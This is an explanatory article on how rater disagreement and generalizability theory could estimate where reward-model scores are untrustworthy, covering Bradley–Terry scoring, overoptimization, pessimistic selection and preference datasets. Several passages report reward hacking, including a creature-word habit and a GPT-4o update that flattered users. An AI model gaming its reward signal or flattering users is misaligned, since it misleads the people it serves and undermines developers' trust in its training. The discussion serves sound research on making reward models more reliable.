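# Using rater disagreement to estimate where reward models are least trustworthy

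## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to distrust its score?

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's response by predicting how much people would like it. To build one, developers show people, called raters, a prompt and some responses, record which response each rater prefers or what rating each one gives, and train a model to predict such judgements for responses that nobody has rated. Human rating is slow and expensive, so developers use the reward model when they need more judgements than raters could supply.

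Raters often disagree. If ten people give ten different marks to one answer, the reward model's single score for it may deserve less trust than its score for an answer on which all ten agree. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, can make this idea precise by dividing the variation in ratings into parts due to prompts, responses, raters and their combinations. Whether those parts show where a reward model is likely to be wrong depends on what "wrong" means for a reward model's score.

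### From choices to scores

Most preference data consist of comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. One person asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. A training set holds thousands of such records, each with a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*₁ and a rejected response *y*₂.

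The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*) and that the chance of a choice depends only on the gap between two rewards:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts *r* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, *r* is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. A score of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same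 prompt. When raters give marks instead of choices, developers can fit *r* to the marks directly, and the model then learns to predict the average mark.

Developers use the score in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. In training, developers use the score to change the language model itself. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Best-of-N is easier to study because the language model doesn't change and the score alone determines which response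 is returned.

### When selection pushes too hard

A reward score is an estimate of quality, and the highest of many estimates tends to be one that is too high. With enough candidates, selection starts to favor responses whose scores are overestimated instead of responses that are better. Overoptimization is the fall in true quality that occurs when selection or training optimizes an imperfect score too strongly. Much of the literature calls it reward hacking.

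*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives a small example. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote N answers to each of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, which have checkable answers, and a reward model picked the answer with the highest score. As N grew, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% at N = 512, so the top-scoring answer was nearly always wrong.

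Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured this curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then selected outputs by the smaller models' scores and tracked how the gold score changed. For best-of-N, the gold score followed *R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and grows slowly with N. The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the later loss, so the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then declines. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), later theoretical work found this rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods similar to best-of-N.

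The same problem occurs in training, though the cases are messier. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to conversations where nobody had asked for the style.

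Whether true quality eventually falls as the reward score rises depends on the kind of error in the score. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the score equals true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, with both normally distributed and the noise equally large for every response. If a response scores some distance above average, its true quality is above average by only Var(*X*)/(Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)) of that distance, on average. When the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. With this kind of noise, true quality keeps rising with the score, so the fall seen in experiments must come from another kind of error, such as noise with extreme values or errors that depend on the response. If errors depend on the response, a cautious selector could avoid responses whose scores are likely to be wrong.

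### Subtracting a penalty

Pessimistic selection chooses the response with the highest value of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − λ*u*(*x*, *y*),

where *u* is an estimate of how uncertain the score is and λ sets the strength of the caution. With λ = 0 it is ordinary best-of-N. Suppose response A has a score of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 1.5, while response B has 2.6 and 0.3. At λ = 0.5 the adjusted scores are 2.25 and 2.45, so B wins. At λ = 0.2 they are 2.70 and 2.54, and A wins.

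One justification for the adjusted score is statistical. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as a lower confidence bound, a value that the true reward probably exceeds. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule from a game against an adversary who can shift the probable rewards downward but incurs a penalty for each shift. If the belief about the reward is a normal distribution, the worst case equals the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and the strength of the penalty determines the multiple.

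The formula does not specify where *u* comes from. If *u* is the same for all N responses, the penalty lowers every score equally and does not change which response is chosen. This holds even for a prompt on which raters disagree strongly, if they disagree equally about every response. To be useful, *u* has to differ between responses to the same prompt and be large where the score is too high. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model cannot supply such a *u* because it outputs only a single number for each response. Hahami and colleagues note that the pessimistic reward is only as informative as the distribution used to compute it.

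### Three reasons to distrust a score

**Too few or noisy labels.** A reward model has to infer its scores from a finite set of judgements, some of them careless. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on what any method can gain from a given amount of data. The gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* passes log *M*, optimizing harder brings no further gain. By this formula, doubling the limit set by the data means raising *M* to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. In the paper's experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons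 to much smaller ones, and the law fitted the results closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. More labels therefore help with this problem, though it takes many more to make a large difference, and individual raters' slips average out as labels accumulate.

When raters disagree about what a good answer is, more labels cannot settle the disagreement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. For the poorer users, that information may decide whether they can afford college. The reward model receives the users' choices but not their incomes, so the paper calls income "hidden context".

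They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This rule counts how many users prefer a response and ignores how much each user gains or loses. Suppose an answer about the grant costs 80 users in 100 1 point of benefit each and gives the other 20 a gain of 10 each. The average benefit is +1.2, yet the answer loses 80% of its comparisons and gets the lower score. Fitting *r* to numerical ratings of benefit would have recovered the average and reversed the ranking, but neither the average nor the Borda count is the right score for both groups.

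*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two datasets in which people had repeatedly judged the same items, and found that raters often split into clusters or opposed camps rather than scattering slightly around a mean, as a simple error model would predict. For example, if five raters give a response 1 and five give it 5, the average is 3, a score none of them chose.

Whether disagreement counts as error also depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who apply the designers' standards to new cases, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority to decide on behalf of a population. If the task is to apply company policy or judge whether a statement is true, there is a right answer, and developers can treat disagreement as noise around it. If raters represent the public, there is no reason to expect them to agree, and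 averaging away their disagreement discards part of what the developer asked for.

**A response unlike those in the training data.** A reward model may predict judgements well on ordinary responses and badly on unfamiliar ones, and optimization tends to produce unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues describe this as a distribution shift, in which developers fit the reward model to one population of responses and then use it to favour responses that were rare or absent in that population. Yu and colleagues blame this shift for the fall in their arithmetic example, so they base *u* on how unfamiliar a response is, without using raters' opinions. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Where the second network's error is large, they take the response to be unfamiliar and lower its score.

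A score can mislead for other reasons too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The company said one likely contributor was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If nearly everyone enjoys flattery, the labels can be plentiful and unanimous and the responses familiar, but the score will still be a poor guide to what serves the user.

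### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the thing itself that more data can't remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data could remove. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for instance, applies this division to rewards by treating disagreement among several trained networks as epistemic and disagreement among human annotators as aleatoric.

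The three reasons for distrust fit this scheme only roughly. Noisy labels, for example, belong to both kinds. A single rater's mistake is random, and collecting more ratings will not make the next rater more careful. But more ratings will give a more precise estimate of the average rating, which is what the reward model is trained to predict.

Whether conflict between raters looks random depends on the model used to describe it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a coin toss, which looks random until someone knows the exact physical state of the coin. In the Pell Grant case, the split between users looks random given only the prompt and the response, but much of it becomes predictable once each user's income is added to the data. The predictable part still isn't an error, because the two groups want different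 answers.

Unfamiliar responses are the hardest problem for the scheme. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all training data come from one region, but the model must predict labels in a second. Labels in the first region are coin flips, while a hidden fact fixes the label in the second. Data from the first region carry no information about that fact, so the uncertainty stays at one bit however many examples are added. One example from the second region removes it. The usual measure counts this uncertainty as epistemic, so Young splits epistemic uncertainty into the kind that more of the same data would reduce and the kind that only data from elsewhere would reduce. Similarly, a million ratings of short answers may leave a reward model's scores for long answers as doubtful as before, while a few hundred ratings of long answers could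 help a good deal.

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, report experiments across many methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Both were about equally good at predicting disagreement among human annotators and at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The experiments did not involve reward models, but they suggest that an estimator's name is not a reliable guide to the cause of the uncertainty it measures.

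It is therefore safer to ask which reason for distrust a candidate for *u* tracks: labels that are too few or too noisy, raters who want different things, or a response unlike anything in the training data. The most common candidate is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same response. Rater disagreement is the other obvious candidate. Generalizability theory can break it down into variance components, which separate a rater who is harsh with everything from raters who disagree about a particular response. Which of the three reasons can disagreement about a particular response reveal?

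## How does generalizability theory divide the variation in ratings?

Generalizability theory divides the error in a score by source and estimates the size of each part. It comes from educational testing, where two examiners often give the same essay different marks. Classical test theory, the older approach, treats an observed score as a true score plus one error term. That term combines the effects of a harsh examiner, an unlucky choice of question and a bad morning, so it is little help to anyone who wants to reduce the error.

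Lee Cronbach, N. Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the founding paper of generalizability theory in 1963. They reinterpreted reliability as a sampling question about how well someone can generalize from one observation to a universe of observations. The statistical tools were older, and Brennan's *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003) names Ronald Fisher, Cyril Burt and others who worked between 1920 and 1955 as influences. According to Brennan and Liao's *Generalizability Theory References* (2020), most researchers date the theory from *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, a 1972 monograph by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) gave a longer and more mathematical account.

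The monograph's central idea, quoted in Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* (1981), is that people who use a score rarely care which examiner gave it, and would ideally have the average over every observation they would have accepted in its place. The monograph calls this average the universe score. For a response to a prompt, it is the average rating that all acceptable raters would give.

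The developer has to decide which raters are acceptable, and no calculation can settle that. A company that wants its policy applied might admit only annotators trained in the policy, while one that wants to know what the public likes would admit any user. The same response can have a different universe score in each case.

### A model for rated responses

Suppose each prompt *x* has several responses *y*, and every rater *a* marks every response. Statisticians say that responses are nested in prompts, because each response answers only one prompt, and that raters are crossed with responses, because every rater marks all of them. The National Council on Measurement in Education's course *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* describes a study of teaching with the same layout, in which a team of raters evaluated teachers on tasks and each teacher had different tasks. Prompts correspond to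 the teachers and responses to the tasks.

Each mark is then a sum of six terms:

rating = mean + prompt + response within prompt + rater + prompt×rater + remainder

Say the average of all marks is 3.5 on a five-point scale. Answers to this prompt tend to score 0.4 above that, and this answer scores 0.8 above the others. The rater is harsh and takes 0.3 off every answer and another 0.2 off answers to this prompt, perhaps because the prompt touches on the rater's own profession. A remainder of −0.2 brings the mark to 4.

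Each term after the mean has a variance across the whole set of ratings, called its variance component. The rest of the section uses the invented values below.

| Component | Symbol | Value | Source of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | σ²(*x*) | 0.30 | Answers to some prompts get higher marks than answers to others |
| Response within prompt | σ²(*y*:*x*) | 0.40 | Answers to the same prompt differ in their average mark |
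| Rater | σ²(*a*) | 0.10 | Some raters are harsher with everything |
| Prompt×rater | σ²(*xa*) | 0.15 | A rater is harsher or kinder than usual with every answer to one prompt |
| Remainder | σ²(*ya*:*x*) | 0.60 | Raters disagree about a particular answer, or make slips |

The terms are uncorrelated, so the components add up to the total variance of a single rating, 1.55. As Brennan explains for a simpler design, this follows mostly from how the theory defines the terms and from random sampling. The ratings need not follow a normal distribution.

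For any one response, the prompt and response terms are the same for every rater, and only the last three terms differ. Their variances sum to 0.85. The square root, 0.92, is the rater spread, which is the standard deviation of the marks that the whole population of raters would give this response. Collecting more marks does not reduce the rater spread, but it does reduce the standard error of the response's average mark, which is the rater spread divided by the square root of the number of raters. The standard error is 0.46 with four raters and 0.23 with sixteen.

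Both figures are averages over all responses. Some answers may divide raters far more than others, and a single value of 0.85 can't be used to identify them. Pessimistic selection needs a *u* that differs between candidates, so the components alone are not enough to calculate it.

### Estimating the components

A G-study is a study that estimates variance components. The traditional method uses mean squares from analysis of variance. To calculate the mean square for raters, for example, one squares the difference between each rater's average mark and the overall average, then adds up the squares. One then multiplies the sum by the number of marks in each rater's average and divides by the number of raters minus one.

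Every mean square mixes several components in known proportions. In a G-study with 50 prompts, five responses to each and four raters who mark all 250 responses, the expected values are:

- remainder: σ²(*ya*:*x*) = 0.60
- prompt×rater: σ²(*ya*:*x*) + 5σ²(*xa*) = 1.35
- response within prompt: σ²(*ya*:*x*) + 4σ²(*y*:*x*) = 2.20
- rater: σ²(*ya*:*x*) + 5σ²(*xa*) + 250σ²(*a*) = 26.35
- prompt: σ²(*ya*:*x*) + 5σ²(*xa*) + 4σ²(*y*:*x*) + 20σ²(*x*) = 8.95

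The researcher computes the mean squares from the data, substitutes them for the expected values and solves for the components. For responses, this gives (2.20 − 0.60)/4 = 0.40.

Real data scatter around the expected values, sometimes widely. Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the Achilles heel of the theory, and of every other theory that involves sampling. By their formula, the response component in this study would have a standard error of about 0.06, which is tolerable for a value of 0.40. The rater component would have a standard error of about 0.09 for a value of 0.10, because the study's thousand marks come from only four raters and so provide only four observations of severity.

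Because the method subtracts one mean square from another, it can also produce a negative estimate, even though a variance cannot be negative. This tends to happen when the true component is close to zero. Brennan reports a study in which 40 people had their blood pressure taken three times in each of several places. For systolic readings taken at work, the estimated component for differences between the repeated readings was slightly negative, so the table shows zero. The 1972 monograph also recommended replacing negative estimates with zero. This is convenient, but Shavelson and Webb warn that it biases the estimates, and they favor Bayesian methods, which rule out negative values from the start.

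Mean squares work best when every rater has marked everything, which is rare outside experiments. In British examinations, routine checks pair examiners in overlapping combinations, and the candidates differ from question to question, so the standard method does not apply directly. *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory* (Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues, 2020) adapts it to analyse one question at a time, with some marks missing.

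A more general solution is a mixed model, a regression that treats prompts, responses and raters as random draws from larger populations and estimates the variances that best fit the data. NCME teaches this method with a standard function in the programming language R. The method works with missing ratings, but it cannot make up for a design that never separates two sources of variation. If each response has one rater and each rater marks one response, no software can determine whether a low mark comes from a poor answer or a harsh rater. NCME calls this "the problem of one".

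### Opinion or slip?

The largest component in the example, 0.60, is also the hardest to interpret because it combines lasting differences of opinion about particular responses with slips. One rater may like bullet points while another can't stand them, and either may misread a sentence or click the wrong button. When each rater scores each response only once, these sources can't be separated because both appear as variation that the other components don't account for.

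We can tell the two apart only if raters repeat some of their ratings. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI evaluation, similarly notes that when a language model attempts each test question only once, a weakness on a particular question looks the same as bad luck. If a rater scores the same response twice, everything except the two slips cancels when we subtract one score from the other, so half the average squared difference estimates the variance of slips.

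Suppose 0.25 of the 0.60 comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves. The other 0.35 is then stable disagreement about particular responses. This split affects how to spend a ratings budget. If the same raters mark all the answers to a prompt, asking one rater twice leaves an error variance of 0.35 + 0.25/2 = 0.475 in comparisons between those answers. Asking two raters once each leaves 0.60/2 = 0.30 at the same cost.

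The reason for distrusting a reward score also depends on whether raters made slips, which are label noise, or stably disagree, which means they want different things. A remainder of 0.60 could come from either one alone or any mixture of the two.

A rater who scores the same response twice and remembers the first mark will repeat it and seem more consistent than they are. If both ratings take place on one afternoon, the analysis counts the rater's mood that afternoon as part of their opinion. Brennan similarly points out that when all the data come from a single occasion, the analysis treats that occasion as the only one that matters, whether or not the researcher meant it to.

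### Relative and absolute error

How much rater error matters depends on how the ratings are used. Best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, so it depends on relative error, the error in those comparisons. A rule such as "never send an answer that would score below 3" depends on absolute error, the gap between a response's observed average and its universe score.

Each kind of error has its own coefficient. The generalizability coefficient is

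universe-score variance / (universe-score variance + relative error variance),

and the dependability coefficient has absolute error variance in place of relative error variance. Both run from 0 to 1. When the choice is among responses to a single prompt, the universe-score variance is the response component, 0.40. The prompt component drops out because it raises or lowers all the candidates together.

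Suppose the same *n* raters mark both *y*₁ and *y*₂. The difference between the two average marks is

(response₁ − response₂) + (average remainder₁ − average remainder₂).

A rater who takes half a mark off everything lowers both responses' scores equally, so the rater term cancels when the two are compared. The prompt×rater term also cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. Only the remainder counts as error, so the coefficient with *n* raters is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.60/*n*), which is 0.40 for one rater and 0.73 for four.

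Now suppose each response has its own four raters. The harsh rater marks *y*₁ but not *y*₂, so *y*₁'s average falls by an eighth of a mark for a reason unrelated to its quality. The rater and prompt×rater terms no longer cancel, so the error variance is (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.60)/4 = 0.21, and the coefficient falls to 0.65.

| Raters per response | Same raters for all candidates | Different raters for each candidate |
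|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The dependability coefficient with four raters is 0.65 in both designs. An absolute judgement always includes the raters' severity, so sharing raters does not improve the coefficient. With separate raters, relative and absolute error are the same.

The generalizability coefficient can also be used to estimate how much of an apparent lead is real. If a response's average rating is one mark above the average for its prompt, the best linear estimate of its true lead is the coefficient times one mark, or 0.73 of a mark with four shared raters. Gao and colleagues used the same ratio for a reward score with independent noise, and here it applies to a panel of people. If a second panel of four raters marked the same responses, its averages would also correlate with the first panel's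 at about 0.73.

The coefficient depends on how much the responses differ as well as on the raters. If the candidate responses come from one language model and resemble each other, the response component might be 0.10 instead of 0.40. The coefficient for four equally careful raters would then be only 0.10/(0.10 + 0.15) = 0.40.

Pooling prompts has the opposite effect. If four raters mark every response in a dataset and a researcher ranks the whole set together, differences between prompts count as real differences between responses. The universe-score variance becomes 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70, the error variance is (0.15 + 0.60)/4, and the coefficient is 0.79. This is higher than 0.73, but pooling doesn't improve anyone's ability to choose among answers to the same prompt. A published reliability for pooled prompts may therefore be too high for best-of-N.

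### Planning with a D-study

A decision study, or D-study, uses the variance components to predict how reliable other rating designs would be. The table above is a small D-study. To reach a coefficient of 0.80 within prompts, the developer needs six raters if the same raters mark every candidate, or nine per candidate if each candidate has its own raters. For 0.90, the numbers are fourteen and twenty.

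The number of observations needed to raise a coefficient climbs steeply near the top of the scale. Brennan calculates that raising a coefficient from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more observations, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more. For this reason he prefers the signal–noise ratio, which is universe-score variance divided by error variance and doubles when the error variance halves.

A D-study can also show that a developer is about to spend money on the wrong facet (a source of variation, such as raters or tasks). In a Californian science assessment that Brennan analyses, students performed five practical tasks and three raters scored each one. The raters hardly differed, with a variance component of only 0.003. But students who did well on one task often did badly on another, and the student×task component was 0.493, larger than the 0.298 for students. With five tasks, adding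 a second rater raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.70 to 0.72, while keeping one rater and doubling the number of tasks raised it to 0.82.

The same trade-off applies when comparing two language models over many prompts. It does not apply when choosing among answers to one prompt, because only more raters, not more prompts, can make the average mark of a single answer more precise.

### Older measures of agreement

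Studies of human ratings usually report a single coefficient instead of variance components. Most of the common coefficients are special cases of the two above or are closely related to them.

| Measure | Typical data | Relation to the components |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical marks | Share of variance due to the things rated, for a single rating in its basic form |
| Spearman–Brown formula | A known reliability | Predicts the coefficient for more ratings when there is one source of error |
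| Cronbach's alpha | Marks from the same raters on everything | Estimate of the generalizability coefficient for the average mark |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories | Agreement beyond chance |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any scale, gaps allowed | One minus observed disagreement over chance disagreement |

Within one prompt, the intraclass correlation for a single shared rater is ρ = 0.40. For *n* = 4 raters, the Spearman–Brown formula, *n*ρ/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), gives 1.6/2.2 = 0.73, which matches the direct calculation. Cronbach's alpha, computed from the four raters' marks, estimates the same value.

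The Spearman–Brown formula fails when several facets contribute error, because it divides all the error by the number of ratings. For the Californian assessment, it predicts that a second rater would raise the coefficient from 0.70 to 0.82, but the true increase was only to 0.72.

Cohen's kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is how often two raters agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 70% of choices between two answers. If each picks the answer on the left half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.40. If each picks the left answer 80% of the time, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is 0.06. Kappa counts a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 2 the same as one between 1 and 5. A weighted version counts larger gaps more heavily. If the weights are the squared distances between ratings, it estimates the intraclass correlation, according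 to Stanford AIMS Lab.

Krippendorff's alpha suits large annotation projects because it works with missing ratings. For numerical ratings, it compares the squared differences between ratings of the same response with those between ratings in general. A harsh rater increases the differences within a response, so alpha counts severity as disagreement. In the example, alpha within one prompt would be about 0.40/1.25 = 0.32, compared with 0.40 for the intraclass correlation that ignores severity. Alpha over many pooled prompts would be about 0.70/1.55 = 0.45. To interpret a dataset's reported reliability, readers need to know which of these calculations produced it.

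### When raters choose between two answers

Asking raters to choose between two answers to the same prompt removes several terms from the model. A rater's general harshness applies equally to both answers, so it doesn't affect the choice. The prompt and prompt×rater terms cancel for the same reason. The choice then depends on the average gap between the two responses, each rater's own departure from that gap, and chance. It can also depend on a new rater effect, since some people tend to choose whichever answer comes first.

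A choice is simpler than a mark but carries less information. If a share *p* of choices goes to *y*₁, the variance of a single choice is *p*(1 − *p*), whatever the reason for the split. Suppose 70% of choices favor *y*₁, so the variance is 0.21. This could be because every rater finds the decision hard and picks *y*₁ with a probability of 70%, or because 70% of raters would always pick *y*₁ and the rest never would. All the variance lies within raters in the first case and between raters in the second, but two different raters agree 58% of the time in both.

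We need to ask the same raters again to distinguish a difficult comparison from a divided public. Raters who find the decision hard would repeat their choice only 58% of the time, while those with fixed opinions would always repeat it.

When raters choose between two answers, the product *p*(1 − *p*) is greatest when *p* is one half, so they disagree most when on average they find the answers equally good. This disagreement is often harmless, because either answer is about as good as the other. When raters mark each answer instead, they can agree closely on both marks even if the answers are equally good. Disagreement over choices therefore depends partly on the gap in reward between the answers, so it is a poor measure of uncertainty about the reward unless the analysis accounts for that gap.

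A mixed model for choices divides the variation in log-odds, the scale used by the Bradley–Terry model. It estimates the average gap and how much raters vary around it. Because the scale has no natural unit, the logistic formula fixes the variance of the chance part at π²/3, about 3.29, and the other components can be interpreted only relative to that figure.

Marks on a short scale have a milder form of the problem, because the calculations above treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this assumption usually defensible when the scale has five or more roughly even categories. When it isn't, a model can estimate each rater's thresholds, the points at which that rater moves from one mark to the next.

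### Reliable ratings can be wrong

A coefficient measures consistency across a particular universe, and a developer can raise it by making the universe smaller. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, a tutorial by Huebner, Skar and Huang, uses 419 texts by schoolchildren, which two raters marked on eight scales from audience awareness to punctuation. If the eight scales are treated as covering everything that good writing means, differences between them are not error. If they are treated as a sample of the many scales someone might have used, those differences count as error, and the same marks give a lower coefficient.

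Brennan uses an argument by the measurement theorist Michael Kane to explain why greater reliability can come with lower validity, which is the degree to which a score measures what it should. In Brennan's made-up example of an essay test, two raters who read the same essay agree well, with a coefficient of 0.71. But the coefficient for the same marks is 0.45 if the aim is to judge how well the student writes in general, because the student might have done better on another topic. Similarly, if a company trains its chatbot raters to apply a rubric the same way, their agreement will rise, but their marks may not reflect what users want any better.

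Errors that all raters share are a more serious problem, unless they raise or lower every mark equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose all raters favor long answers, and this shared taste, which has nothing to do with quality, accounts for 0.20 of the 0.40 response component. The coefficient with four raters is still 0.73, but quality accounts for only 0.20/0.55 = 36% of the variance in their average marks. As the number of raters grows, the coefficient approaches 1 and the share due to quality approaches 50%.

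The shared taste makes the ratings look more reliable. Without it, the response component would be 0.20 and the coefficient 0.57. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe the same effect in test scores, where bias can lower validity but raises reliability because its variance counts as true-score variance.

Engineers use the term "common-mode error" for an error shared by all members of a group. Rater disagreement cannot reveal such an error, because all the raters make it. In the example, the long answers get high marks, and raters may disagree about them no more than about the short ones. A penalty based on disagreement would then leave the long answers' advantage intact.

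Changing the design reveals some shared errors. If all raters favor the answer they see first, showing each pair in both orders will make them contradict themselves, as Stanford AIMS Lab suggests for language models that act as judges. Reordering won't reveal a shared preference for long or flattering answers. Detecting that preference requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a problem with a checkable answer or a record of whether the advice worked.

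## What do real preference data show about who disagrees, and over what?

Raters disagree so often that one person's choice between two answers is weak evidence of what the next person would choose. Researchers who have read contested pairs attribute most of the disagreement to taste and to vague prompts. But few raters have judged the same pair twice, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences of opinion and how much comes from raters who would choose differently the second time.

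### Five datasets and their designs

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), four raters from a pool of 227 judged each pair, two of them experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. Each rater chose a response or declared a tie, and marked any preference as clear or slight. The release includes an identifier for each rater.

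In HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, raters score two responses to each prompt for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, rather than choosing between them. Three people score each pair, and one or two more join if the first three disagree. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that the original release gives only aggregated scores, without rater identities. The release also leaves out pairs with high disagreement, which cut the dataset from about 12,000 pairs to about 10,000. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put those pairs back and released the individual scores.

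Other projects have far more raters per item. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes two sets of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, one of 350 conversations with 123 raters each and one of 990 conversations with 60 to 70 raters each. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, raters judged only the responses in their own conversations, so no two of them rated the same response.

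| Dataset | What raters judge | Raters per item | What researchers can estimate | What they can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Pairs of responses | 4 | Average preference for each pair, habits of individual raters, gaps between experts and crowdworkers | Stable opinions and slips |
| HelpSteer2 | Two responses per prompt | 3–5 | Prompt and response components, total disagreement | Harsh raters and disagreement about one response, if identities are missing |
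| DICES | Last reply in a conversation | 60–123 | Harshness of each rater, rater spread for each conversation | Effects of the prompt and of the response |
| PluriHarms | Prompts without responses | 100 | Harshness of each rater, rater spread for each prompt | Stable opinions and slips |
| PRISM | Responses in the rater's own conversations | 1 | How one person's marks vary | Harsh raters and poor responses |

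Some people mark everything low, and an analyst needs rater identities to find them and subtract the effect. Otherwise, their low marks look like disagreement about each response separately. In the previous section's invented example, an analyst without identities would see a variance of 0.85 but couldn't tell that harshness accounts for 0.25 of it.

Disagreement can't be detected when only one rater judges each response. Developers often collect data this way to save money, and *ResponseRank* imitates this practice by keeping one randomly chosen judgment per MultiPref pair.

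Even four raters are too few to show how divisive a single pair is. If ratings are roughly normal, the standard error of their estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2(*n* − 1)) of its value with *n* raters, which is 41% for four raters and 7% for 100. MultiPref, with four raters per pair, can therefore show patterns across thousands of pairs, but it can't reliably rank individual pairs by how much they divide people. DICES and PluriHarms have enough raters to rank items this way, but they contain no competing responses to the same prompt. A penalty for pessimistic selection would require both many raters per item and competing responses, and none of the five datasets has both.

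### How much do raters agree?

Zhang and colleagues report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Since this version of kappa approximates an intraclass correlation, raters' shared view of the response pairs accounts for only about 27% of the variance in single judgments in MultiPref and 39% in HelpSteer2. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of four MultiPref ratings would have a reliability of about 0.59. Reaching 0.80 would take eleven raters per pair for MultiPref and seven for HelpSteer2.

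Dataset developers can raise these agreement figures considerably. HelpSteer2's developers worked with their vendor on how raters interpreted the guidelines and removed ratings that were far from the others. They reported that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Some of that gain may come from fewer misunderstandings, but removing outlying ratings also raises agreement, whether or not those ratings were reasonable.

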